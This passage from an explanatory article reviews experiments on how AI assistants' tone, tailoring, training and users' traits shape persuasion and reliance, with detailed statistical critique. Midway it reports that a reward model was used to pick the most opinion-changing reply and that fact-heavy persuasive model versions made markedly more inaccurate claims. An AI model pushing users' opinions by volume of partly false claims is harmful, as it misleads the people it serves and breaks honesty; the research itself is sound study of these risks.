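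Yazan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why participants who reported knowing more about AI followed its advice more. These participants may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it. The researchers tested neither explanation. They also point out that a self-rating may partly measure confidence. Participants rated their familiarity with terms such as "transformer" but didn't have to explain them. Still, in the older web skills questionnaire that the researchers adapted, familiarity with specific terms predicted people's observed skills better than a general rating of their own ability did.

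The other characteristic was agreeableness, the personality trait of being trusting and cooperative. More agreeable people were less likely to follow the assistant (β = −.142, p = .032), perhaps because they preferred to stay with the experts' recommendation. Agreeableness had almost no relationship with opinion change (β = −.014, p = .803).

The evidence for agreeableness is weaker than the evidence for literacy. The questionnaire measured agreeableness with only two items, one about being generally trusting and one about finding fault with others. Agreeableness was also one of five personality traits in the model. If none of the five were related to reliance, there would still be roughly a 15% chance that at least one would reach p = .032. For both literacy and agreeableness, a significant result for decisions and a non-significant one for opinions doesn't by itself show that the two outcomes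 have different causes.

### Trust

After their second decision, participants filled in two trust scales. Emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. Competent trust meant considering it honest, unbiased and of integrity. (Despite the name, none of the competent-trust questions asked whether the assistant was any good at analysing flood budgets.)

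Competent trust predicted both outcomes. People who scored higher on it lost more confidence in the experts (β = .196, p = .030) and were more likely to reject the budget (β = .209, p = .040). Emotional trust predicted less persuasion (β = −.200, p = .015) but did not significantly predict reliance (β = .114, p = .243).

People who felt comfortable relying on the assistant were less persuaded by it than people who had the same competent trust but felt less comfortable. Emotional and competent trust were closely correlated (about .77), and the model estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. Among people with equal emotional trust, an extra point of competent trust went with a fall in confidence that was 3.5 points larger. Among people with equal competent trust, an extra point of emotional trust went with a fall that was 2.9 points smaller. For someone a point higher on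 both, these nearly cancel out, leaving a difference of about half a point. Persuasion therefore depended little on how much people trusted the assistant overall and more on the balance between the two kinds of trust, and confidence fell most among people who found the assistant more honest than comforting.

The researchers connect this with evidence that people are less likely to defer to someone who seems warm but incompetent. This explanation may be right, but estimates can be unstable when two closely correlated measures get opposite signs in the same model. Showing that the pattern is real would take another experiment.

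Neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion or reliance through trust, because neither significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. On the 7-point scale, average emotional trust was between 4.4 and 4.6 in all four conditions, and average competent trust was between 4.8 and 5.1. The estimated effects on persuasion by way of trust were therefore close to zero (−.007 for warmth and −.006 for tailoring, compared with direct effects of about −.15 each), as were those on reliance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistants may already have been friendly enough, and that tailoring gave people little reason for extra trust because the assistant changed only its examples and never agreed with the user.

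Trust also doesn't explain who switched. People with higher AI literacy trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more, while agreeable people trusted it more but followed its advice less. Frequent chatbot users trusted it more than occasional users but weren't significantly more likely to switch.

### Why was the plain assistant the most persuasive?

The researchers offer several explanations for why each cue weakened the arguments when used alone but the two together did not. They tested none of these explanations directly, and each explains one of these results better than the other.

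Perhaps the plain assistant came across as cold but competent. This idea draws on *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022), in which people read a shower foam review attributed to lawyers, career women, housewives, disabled people or students. In the first experiment, with 92 participants, readers rated the product more favourably when the review was attributed to groups they saw as competent but cold, such as lawyers (an average of 3.49 on a 7-point scale), than when it was attributed to groups they saw as warm but less competent (2.45).

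In a second experiment with 203 participants, some people first imagined crossing a rope course without touching the ropes, which was meant to make them care about accuracy. The others imagined crossing it hand in hand with teammates. Competent, cold groups did better after the accuracy exercise and warm groups after the teamwork exercise, although the evidence for this reversal was weak (p = .046). Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy, so a businesslike assistant might have an advantage there.

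But the first of those experiments gave mixed evidence on whether warmth itself does harm. Readers saw students as warm and fairly competent, and students were about as persuasive as the cold, competent groups. Yet when Linne and colleagues controlled for perceived competence, sources that seemed warmer were slightly less persuasive (β = −.16, p = .039). They didn't find this again among the readers who did the accuracy exercise in the second experiment. If warmth itself does little harm, a friendly tone would have to reduce persuasion by making the assistant look less competent. Yazan and colleagues think the emojis may have done this, because emoticons make writers seem less competent in formal settings. Their closest measure of perceived competence is competent trust, which was highest for the plain assistant (5.09, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others). But that difference could easily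 be chance, and the questions were about honesty. The explanation also doesn't fit the crossover, because the assistant with both cues had the lowest competent trust but was the second most persuasive.

Another explanation is dilution. Tailored answers were roughly 119 words long, compared with 98 for untailored ones. The extra words mentioned the user's background and drew analogies with it, but contained no information about the budget. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details can weaken the influence of relevant ones on people's judgments. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes this partly to people assuming, as they do in everyday conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. A user who reads about hospital wards may try to take the wards into account and give less weight to the argument.

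Dilution isn't automatic, though. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart re-examined the classic finding that irrelevant details about a person made people rely less on the category that person belonged to. They argue that the details had this effect by making the person seem less typical of the category, and that other details can remove or reverse it. By the same reasoning, an analogy that fits an argument well might strengthen the argument.

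Dilution could explain why tailoring made the neutral assistant less persuasive. It can't explain why warmth did the same, because the warm and neutral answers were equally long. The researchers acknowledge that it can't explain the crossover either, because tailoring added the same 21 words to the warm assistant's answers without making them less persuasive. When they added answer length and readability to their model (warmth and tailoring had both made the text easier to read), the interaction remained significant, but the separate effects of warmth and tailoring did not. Because length and readability changed along with the cues, the model can't show whether tailoring alone reduced persuasion through its content or through the extra words.

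The public data set points to another possible difference between the groups. Only participants in the tailored conditions supplied personal information, according to *Contextualization and Reliance* (Yazan, 2026). If so, they had also spent time describing their work and hobbies before they read about the flood, and they knew where the assistant's references came from. Like the additional words, this difference could have contributed to the effect of tailoring alone, but it was the same for both tones.

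A mismatch between tone and tailoring is the explanation that best fits the crossover. People judge a chatbot by what they expect of it, and a remark about their hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant but out of place from an impersonal one. This would explain why tailoring reduced persuasion only when the tone was neutral. It is less clear why warmth without tailoring would also be a mismatch. Perhaps praise sounds hollow from an assistant that shows no knowledge of the person, but participants weren't asked whether anything seemed out of place.

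A similar experiment shows that combining friendliness with tailoring doesn't always help. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either shifted its stated opinion towards the user's or kept to a balanced view. People found the neutral assistant more authentic and trusted it more when it adapted to them, but adapting had the opposite effect for the complimentary one. Sun and Wang had reasoned beforehand that several pleasing signals together might make people suspect the assistant's behaviour was strategic.

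On that reasoning, the warm and tailored assistant in the flood experiment should have done worst. The two results may be compatible because the assistants adapted differently. Sun and Wang's assistant changed its opinion to please the user, which looks like flattery when combined with compliments. The assistant in the flood experiment kept its arguments and changed only the examples. The results also concern different outcomes, since Sun and Wang measured trust, which neither cue changed in the flood experiment.

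Yazan and colleagues list three main limits of their experiment. The city was fictional and the decision had no consequences for participants, all participants lived in the United Kingdom, and tailoring took only one form, an open reference to the user's background. An assistant that chose examples to suit the user without saying so, or that appealed to the user's moral values, might have a different effect.

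## Does that experiment show different drivers?

Warmth and tailoring, when used alone, had statistically significant effects on people's confidence in the experts but not on their decisions about the budget. AI literacy had a significant effect on decisions but not on confidence. Yazan and colleagues tested each effect only against zero, in one statistical model for confidence and another for decisions. They didn't test the difference between effects, so these results don't show that opinions depend on the assistant and decisions depend on the user.

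### Testing the difference

A standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. One estimate can therefore be significant and another not, even when the two are close together.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, imagines two experiments that find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the effect of 25 is significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be chance. Gelman and Stern (2006) made the argument in "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant."

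Many people find this surprising. In *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"* (2019), Born describes showing neuroscience students those same numbers as results for two imaginary drugs. Most of the class votes that the "significant" drug works better, although the comparison between the two drugs has a p-value of only .29. Even a large gap between p-values can be weak evidence that two results differ. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that p = .005 and p = .2 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the results differ by about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

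In a well-known study of the hormone oxytocin, researchers made the same kind of inference as the one about persuasion and reliance. Calin-Jageman and Cumming (2019), in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, report that the researchers found a significant effect on a game involving trust (p = .04, one-tailed) and none on a game involving only risk (p = .98). They concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, but they did not test whether its effects on the two games differed.

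For the flood-budget experiment, a rough version of the missing test needs only the published estimates. Warmth had an effect of −.150 on persuasion (standard error .070) and −.042 on reliance (standard error .081):

difference = −.150 − (−.042) = −.108

standard error of the difference = √(.070² + .081²) = .107

The difference between warmth's effects on the two outcomes is about one standard error. If warmth affected both equally, about 31% of such experiments would still produce a difference at least this large. The last two columns of the table below repeat this calculation for other factors. Those columns are rough calculations from the published estimates and don't appear in the paper.

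| | Persuasion, β (standard error) | Reliance, β (standard error) | Difference (calculated) | Size in standard errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth alone | −.150 (.070) | −.042 (.081) | −.108 | 1.0 |
| Tailoring alone | −.148 (.069) | −.011 (.084) | −.137 | 1.3 |
| Warmth × tailoring | .203 (.085) | .081 (.105) | .122 | 0.9 |
| AI literacy | .082 (.067) | .176 (.067) | −.094 | 1.0 |
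| Agreeableness | −.014 (.056) | −.142 (.066) | .128 | 1.5 |
| Competent trust | .196 (.090) | .209 (.102) | −.013 | 0.1 |
| Emotional trust | −.200 (.082) | .114 (.097) | −.314 | 2.5 |

The experiment gives no good reason to think that warmth, tailoring, their interaction or AI literacy affects the two outcomes differently, but it doesn't show that their effects are the same. Competent trust predicted both outcomes about equally well.

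Emotional trust is the exception. People who felt more comfortable relying on the assistant were less persuaded by it and, if anything, more likely to follow its advice. This is the experiment's best statistical evidence that any predictor relates differently to the two outcomes, but it is fragile. The two models share twelve predictors, and if all of them related to both outcomes in the same way, there would still be roughly a 16% chance of at least one gap this large. Emotional trust was also closely correlated with competent trust, and participants reported it only after deciding. Even if the result held up, it wouldn't support a division between the assistant's side and the user's side, because emotional trust may reflect both the user and the conversation.

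The calculation makes two questionable assumptions. One is that the errors in the two estimates are independent. They probably aren't, because the same people supplied both outcomes, and someone who lost a lot of confidence in the experts was presumably more likely to reject their budget. A positive correlation would make the estimated differences more precise. With a correlation of .5, the differences for warmth, tailoring, their interaction and literacy would be between 1.3 and 1.8 standard errors, which is still not significant. The difference for agreeableness would be barely significant, at 2.1 standard errors.

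The other assumption is that the two scales are comparable. The persuasion estimates are in standard deviations of the observed change in a 0–100 rating. The reliance estimates come from a probit model, which assumes that each yes-or-no answer reflects a hidden inclination to reject the budget, and they are in standard deviations of that inclination. A tenth of a standard deviation may not mean the same thing on both scales.

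A joint model of both outcomes would deal with the first problem. *Uneven automation*, a study of art and design students, took a similar approach. It first found that students in different fields differed on some questionnaire measures and not on others. It then put all six measures on a common scale in a single model to test whether the gap between fields depended on the measure, and found that it did. For example, the gap between fine art and design students was 0.20 standard deviations larger for how useful they found AI than for their anxiety about authorship.

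A joint model fitted to the public raw data for the flood budget would estimate the correlation between the two outcomes and give a confidence interval for each difference. It wouldn't fully solve the problem of scale, because someone would still have to decide how many points of confidence equal one changed vote.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

A non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect if the experiment was unlikely to detect a real one. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* explains that such a result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. The data may be equally unsurprising if there is an effect.

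There were about 70 initial approvers in each condition, and 57% of them switched. For a comparison between two such groups:

standard error = √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 70) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points

gap found 80% of the time = 2.8 × 8.4 = about 23 points

The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to exceed that threshold in 80% of experiments. So the experiment could reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 57% and 34%, but not one much smaller.

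A 23-point gap may be more than we should expect. Warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points, or about 0.32 standard deviations. If it also reduced people's inclination to reject the budget by 0.32 standard deviations, and those inclinations follow a bell curve, the switch rate would drop from 57% to about 44%. The experiment would detect a gap that size, 12 to 13 points, only about one time in three.

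An effect of 0.32 standard deviations would be easier to detect in the confidence ratings, where the chance of detecting it is about 63%. So even if warmth had the same effect on both outcomes, an experiment of this size would quite often find a significant effect on confidence but not on decisions. This would happen 0.63 × 0.67 = 42% of the time if the errors were independent, and somewhat less often if they were correlated. The opposite pattern would appear only about 12% of the time.

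The observed switch rates are compatible with an effect of that size. The switch rate was 2.8 points lower with warmth alone than with the plain assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point decrease to a 13-point increase. The interaction between warmth and tailoring was 5 points, with an interval from −18 to 28. An interaction as large as the one for confidence, about 19 points, would be well inside that interval.

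The estimates for decisions also have the same signs as those for confidence. Each cue alone slightly reduced switching, and the interaction was positive. The match could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that tone affects opinions and decisions in opposite ways.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 12 to 13 points, the experiment would need about 240 initial approvers per condition, or roughly 1,340 people in total if about 71% approve at first, as they did here. Showing that warmth affects the two outcomes differently would take about 3,100 people, if the true difference were as large as the observed one and the errors were independent.

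### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Part of the problem is that people made a yes-or-no decision. If each person had an inclination to reject the budget, from 0 to 100, and voted against it above 50, a move from 48 to 52 would count as a switch, but a much larger move from 10 to 45 would not.

If people's inclinations follow a bell curve and their votes split 57–43, a yes-or-no vote carries about 63% as much information about the difference between two groups as the inclination itself would, so 70 votes are about as informative as 44 measured inclinations. The people who rejected the budget from the start added little information about that difference, because about nine in ten of them rejected it again whichever assistant they talked to. The confidence ratings, by contrast, could rise or fall for nearly all 407 participants.

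The researchers had good reason to ask for a vote, because many real decisions are yes-or-no and a rating of how much someone feels like approving a budget is closer to an opinion than to a decision. They could also have asked for the largest budget each person would approve, which is still a decision but would detect smaller changes.

### Confidence in experts and approval of a budget

The two questions were also about different things. One was "How confident are you in the expert evaluation?" and the other was whether participants would approve the recommended budget "as is".

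The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein dealt with this problem in 1977, when many researchers doubted that attitudes predicted behaviour at all. They argued that the predictions often failed because researchers measured attitudes towards one thing and behaviour towards another. They described both attitudes and behaviours by action, target, context and time. Under their correspondence principle, an attitude should predict a behaviour well only when the two measures match, above all in action and target. For example, a person's attitude to taking the bus to work on Monday should be a much better predictor of whether she takes it than her general attitude to the environment.

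In the flood-budget experiment, the target of the confidence question is the experts' evaluation, while the target of the decision is the budget itself. Only the decision specifies an action, which is approval. The words "as is" make the two questions differ further, because even someone who would cut the budget by only 5% should vote no.

The assistant argued about both targets, and its tone may have affected how people judged the experts but not the price. A difference between the two results would then reflect a difference between two opinions, not anything about decisions as such. Even the largest joint model couldn't rule this out.

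Researchers could fix this by also asking people to rate, from 0 to 100, how good an idea it would be to approve the budget as it stands. If the assistant's tone changed this rating but not the vote, the case for different drivers would be much stronger.

### What if nobody had talked to an assistant?

All 407 participants talked to an assistant, so the experiment has no control group for either outcome. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) advises researchers to treat conclusions about before-and-after changes as tentative in such cases.

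Among people who initially rejected the budget, 9.5% switched towards the experts' position, against the assistant's arguments. If initial approvers were equally likely to switch when asked again, the repeated question would account for roughly 10 of the 57 points. But approvers may have been more likely to switch, since being asked twice whether to approve an expensive budget might make people suspect that something is wrong with it.

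There is a better argument for different drivers than the significance tests, but it depends on the missing group. Warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by about two-thirds, from 11.5 points to 4.0. If the plain assistant's arguments caused all of the 60% switch rate, and warmth also reduced their effect on decisions by two-thirds, only about 20% of approvers would have switched with the warm assistant. In fact 58% did, and chance is a very poor explanation for a gap that large.

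If 40% of approvers would have switched without any assistant, the plain assistant's influence would be only 20 points. Removing two-thirds of it would lower the switch rate by about 13 points, which the experiment would probably not detect. Forty percent seems high for the effect of merely repeating a question, so the proportional argument is somewhat convincing. But the two-thirds figure is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the effect of warmth alone runs from about 1 point to 14 points, so warmth may have removed only a tenth of the assistant's influence on confidence. If it also removed only a tenth of the influence on decisions, an experiment of this size would not detect the change.

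With a control group, researchers could compare how much of the assistant's influence each cue removed. To find out whether that influence came from the arguments or from deference, they would still need to vary reasons and recommendations separately.

### Randomized tone and self-rated literacy

The researchers randomized the assistant's tone but only measured AI literacy. People who know what "retrieval-augmented generation" means may also be younger, work in different jobs, or have different views on public spending, and any of these could make them more willing to vote down a budget. The statistical model adjusts for personality, trust and how often people use chatbots, but not for age, sex, education or politics. Participants also rated their literacy after making their second decision. Siding with an AI against human experts may have made some of them feel slightly more knowledgeable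 about AI.

So the literacy result is weaker evidence of causation than the tone result, even though both appear as coefficients in the same table. Researchers could test whether literacy is a cause by randomly assigning some participants a short lesson on how language models work and checking whether they follow the advice more than the others do.

Comparing the *sizes* of the two coefficients is also misleading. The effect of warmth depends on how much warmer the researchers made the assistant, and its warmth rating rose by less than one point on a 7-point scale. The coefficient for literacy reflects the whole range of self-rated literacy among the participants, from people who recognized none of the terms to people who said they knew them all. A larger coefficient for literacy therefore doesn't show that decisions depend more on the user than on the assistant. A different change to the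 assistant, such as weaker arguments, might matter far more than literacy.

### The change between the two versions

Yazan and colleagues published two versions of their results, and only the revision suggests that AI literacy affects reliance but not persuasion. In the first version, people with higher literacy were both more persuaded by the assistant and more likely to follow its advice. In the revision, higher literacy was linked only to following the advice.

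| Relationship, β (p-value) | First version, 380 people | Revision, 407 people |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy and persuasion | .194 (.001) | .082 (.219) |
| Literacy and reliance | .167 (.020) | .176 (.008) |
| Extraversion and persuasion | .111 (.045) | .042 (.447) |
| Neuroticism and persuasion | −.132 (.020) | −.099 (.101) |
| Agreeableness and reliance | −.140 (.046) | −.142 (.032) |
| Warmth × tailoring and persuasion | .259 (.002) | .203 (.017) |

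The first version doesn't fit this division. Three user characteristics predicted how much users' confidence fell, and literacy predicted both outcomes about equally.

The main known difference is that the researchers originally removed 27 people as outliers. They dropped participants whose change in confidence was far from typical and flagged those with an unusually strong influence on the regression for persuasion. Both criteria depend on the outcome the researchers were trying to explain. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, because it uses the same data to choose the cases and to test the hypothesis. Someone whose confidence in the experts fell from 90 to 5 may have misused the slider, or may be the most persuaded person in the experiment. Dropping such people makes the remaining data look more orderly and can make weak relationships look strong.

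The revision is therefore more trustworthy on this point. The reliance estimates hardly changed, which makes sense because a yes-or-no vote has no extreme values to remove.

But the 27 extra people can't fully explain the difference between the two versions. Average emotional trust was 4.98 in the first version and 4.52 in the revision. To lower the average that far, those 27 people would have to average about −2 on a scale that starts at 1. The researchers must also have changed how they scored or selected the trust answers. Because the model estimates the effect of literacy while holding trust constant, that change may have affected the literacy result too.

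The gap between the two literacy coefficients is about one standard error in the revision and was close to zero in the first version. Neither version is good evidence that literacy affects decisions more than opinions. Whether literacy appears to affect opinions at all depends on how the researchers handled the data.

### Steady switching, uneven persuasion

Of the 73 people who initially approved the budget and then talked to the warm, untailored assistant, 42 rejected the budget afterwards. A company that tested the same four assistants but measured only confidence in the experts might have judged this one nearly harmless.

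Across the four assistants, the average fall in confidence varied almost threefold, but the switch rate hardly varied. Each switch rate has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points, so the true rates may be less uniform than they look. But all four switch rates are high, and the objections about significance and sample size don't change that.

The averages don't show whether the people who switched were the same people who lost confidence. In the first version's sample, 42–44% of the people who talked to each of the two single-cue assistants lost confidence in the experts, and about 34% gained it. The average changes were small partly because people moved in opposite directions. In the revised data, the standard deviation of the confidence ratings rose from 18 points before the conversation to 23 afterwards, which also suggests that people reacted differently from one another.

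About 40% of the people who talked to those two assistants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. A similar share became less confident in the experts, so these could be mostly the same people. If they are, opinions and decisions were much more closely linked than the group averages suggest. But many of the switchers may have stayed as confident in the experts or become more so, in which case something other than doubt about the experts changed their votes. Counting how many switchers lost confidence would distinguish these possibilities, and it should be possible with the public data.

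## What decides how far an assistant moves someone's opinion?

The flood-budget experiment is too small to show how much an assistant's design matters for persuasion in general. Other researchers have run much larger experiments that measured only opinions. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with 19 language models.

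### Scale, post-training and prompts

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of the models, and then rated it again. Each conversation covered one of 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so each effect below is the difference between two groups' final ratings, in points on that scale.

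Talking to a model changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments did. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers compared assistants that differed in scale (the computing power used for a model's initial training) and post-training (the further training that shapes how the model answers). They also tested different instructions in the prompt, and gave some assistants personal information about the user.

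| Change to the assistant | Persuasion without it (points) | Added by the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

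The figure for scale is a trend across models of very different sizes. The trend was slightly steeper (1.8 points) among models the researchers post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models it was only 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Commercial developers post-train their models differently, which could hide an effect of scale. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger.

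That version was also more persuasive than the GPT-4o of August 2024, although the two are thought to be the same size. The 3.5-point difference is larger than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they can attribute the gain to post-training but not to any particular part of it.

They also tried their own post-training. In one method, they trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the assistant produced at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model was at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added only 0.3 points, which was not statistically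 significant.

### Information and accuracy

Each assistant followed one of eight persuasion strategies, or simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simple instruction. These were moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening without judgment. (People may respond differently when a human listens to them.)

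Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

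This makes information the best candidate for what drives persuasion, but the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make an assistant more specific or confident. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was .77, but its interval ran from .09 to .99. A better test would vary only the number of facts in the answers and keep their length and tone the same.

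Even that test wouldn't show that people weigh the facts, because the number of arguments can itself persuade them. A user who receives 25 claims in nine minutes can't check many of them and may conclude that anyone with so much evidence is probably right.

The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other instructions but 62% when it was told to use facts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on this research and on a study of elections, adds that chatbots were especially likely to get facts wrong when they supported right-wing positions.

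The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making them less persuasive, so accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict.

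### Does it help to know the user?

Personal information added less than any other change in the table. The researchers tried three ways of using it, and none added more than one point in any experiment. The simplest was to put the user's first rating and written reasons into the prompt. The other two used these data, along with nine facts such as age and party, to train the assistant or the reward model.

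The main evidence for a larger effect comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received demographic information about the participant. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it. For GPT-4 without the information, the increase was 22%, which was not statistically significant.

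The 81% figure combines two differences, because the informed GPT-4 is both an AI and better informed than the human. Dividing one ratio by the other isolates the effect of the information:

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.486

The information raised the odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant (p = .04), but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error, which changed the p-value to .07. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. As in the flood-budget experiment, one result was significant and the other was not, but the two did not differ significantly from each other.

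Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to an AI that promoted one of the two leading candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland in 2024 or 2025 (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In the United States, conversations of about six minutes shifted support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues added a comparison group whose assistant did not personalize its arguments and found no significant difference between the groups.

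This doesn't contradict the small benefit Hackenburg and colleagues found. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 points, so most experiments would miss it. An effect this small is also well within the interval Salvi and colleagues report, so all three results could be correct.

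The results of a fourth experiment don't support personalization, although they appear to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2026), Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned 266 Americans to debate a controversial topic with a standard chatbot, debate it with a personalized one, or read a fixed statement opposing their view. The personalized chatbot had information about people's demographics, some of their traits, their attitudes to AI, and their reasons for their opinion. On a 5-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalized one.

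Jiang and colleagues write that personalization amplified the change. But neither chatbot differed significantly from the fixed statement, and they didn't report a test of one chatbot against the other. Going by the published averages and standard deviations, the 0.06-point gap between the chatbots is only about a third of its standard error. They also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's view would count the same as one who moved toward it.

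The chatbots' positions changed more than the users' did. Both chatbots started out opposed to the user, but by the end the standard one had moved 1.2 points towards the user's position and the personalized one had moved 1.5 points. This suggests one way personal information could make an assistant less persuasive. With information about why a user holds an opinion, an assistant can find points of agreement as well as arguments against it.

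### Why the experiments on tailoring disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different comparison groups. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares an AI given personal information to a person without it, while Jiang and colleagues compare a personalized chatbot to a page of text. Neither comparison shows what personal information adds to an AI conversation. Measuring that requires a comparison group that talks to the same AI without the information, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

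Even then, the comparison assistant tailors its replies to what the user writes. If Dev tells a standard chatbot that he doesn't trust old boilers in winter, it will probably talk about reliability in winter. A personalized assistant has that information one or two messages sooner, so its advantage may be small. The same information could matter more in a leaflet or a single email, where the writer gets no reply.

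"Tailoring" can also mean either choosing different arguments or changing only the examples. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed the first kind, in which an assistant that knows a user's reasons can choose different arguments. In the flood-budget experiment, only the examples changed, which reduced persuasion when the tone was neutral. Choosing a better argument gives the user a new reason, but an analogy with the user's hobby doesn't. A fair test would compare chosen arguments, added analogies and no tailoring, using the same people and topic.

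### Different opinions and different amounts of change

The comparisons so far have been between assistants. It is harder to test whether persuasion also depends on the user, because people with different opinions may still respond to an argument in the same way.

Suppose homeowners who enjoy repairing things rate the boiler repair at 60 out of 100, and other homeowners rate it at 30. After talking to the assistant, the first group rates it at 70 and the second at 40. Both groups moved 10 points, so knowing that someone enjoys repairs helps predict their opinion before and after the conversation, but not how far the assistant moves them. If the ratings had gone from 60 to 62 and from 30 to 45, the assistant's effect would depend on the user.

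The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that the first pattern is the usual one. He says that members of different groups, including supporters of opposing parties, move in the same direction and by similar amounts when they receive the same information, so their opinions before and after would form parallel lines on a graph. Hackenburg and colleagues cite his book and other research showing that new information shifts attitudes largely regardless of people's starting beliefs or demographics.

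They see their own personalization result as further support. If different people needed very different arguments, an assistant that knew its user should have been much more persuasive. Its advantage was small, so people probably don't differ much in what persuades them.

Personalization helps only if people differ in which argument works best on them, so its small effect is compatible with some users being much easier to persuade than others. Suppose facts would move Ana's rating by 12 points and a story would move it by 8, while facts would move Dev's by 3 and a story by 2. Ana is four times as persuadable as Dev, but facts work best for both, so an assistant gains nothing by finding out which of them it is talking to.

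In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, averaged over the versions of the assistant, the assistant moved opinions by 9.4 points among all participants and by 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the position it argued for. If about half of the participants initially disagreed, the other half moved by less than 4 points on average.

This difference may not reflect how open people are to persuasion, since someone who already rates a statement at 90 can rise by only 10 points and has probably heard many of the arguments for it. Still, it shows that one characteristic of the user, their starting opinion, strongly affects how far an assistant moves them, which limits how literally we can take the idea of parallel lines.

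### Are some people easier to persuade?

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, report that personality and trust matter a great deal. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italians each talked with one of four language models once a week for four weeks, keeping the same model and topic throughout. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics.

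After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. Those who trusted language models more reported more change, as did those who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). Trust was the strongest predictor. The researchers measured trust before the conversations, unlike in the flood-budget experiment.

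But participants were reporting how much they thought they had changed. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading these answers as a sense of having been influenced, rather than as a lasting change of belief. When asked how convinced they still were of their original arguments, participants gave fairly stable answers over the four weeks. People who trust language models may be more willing to say that one changed their mind, whether or not it did.

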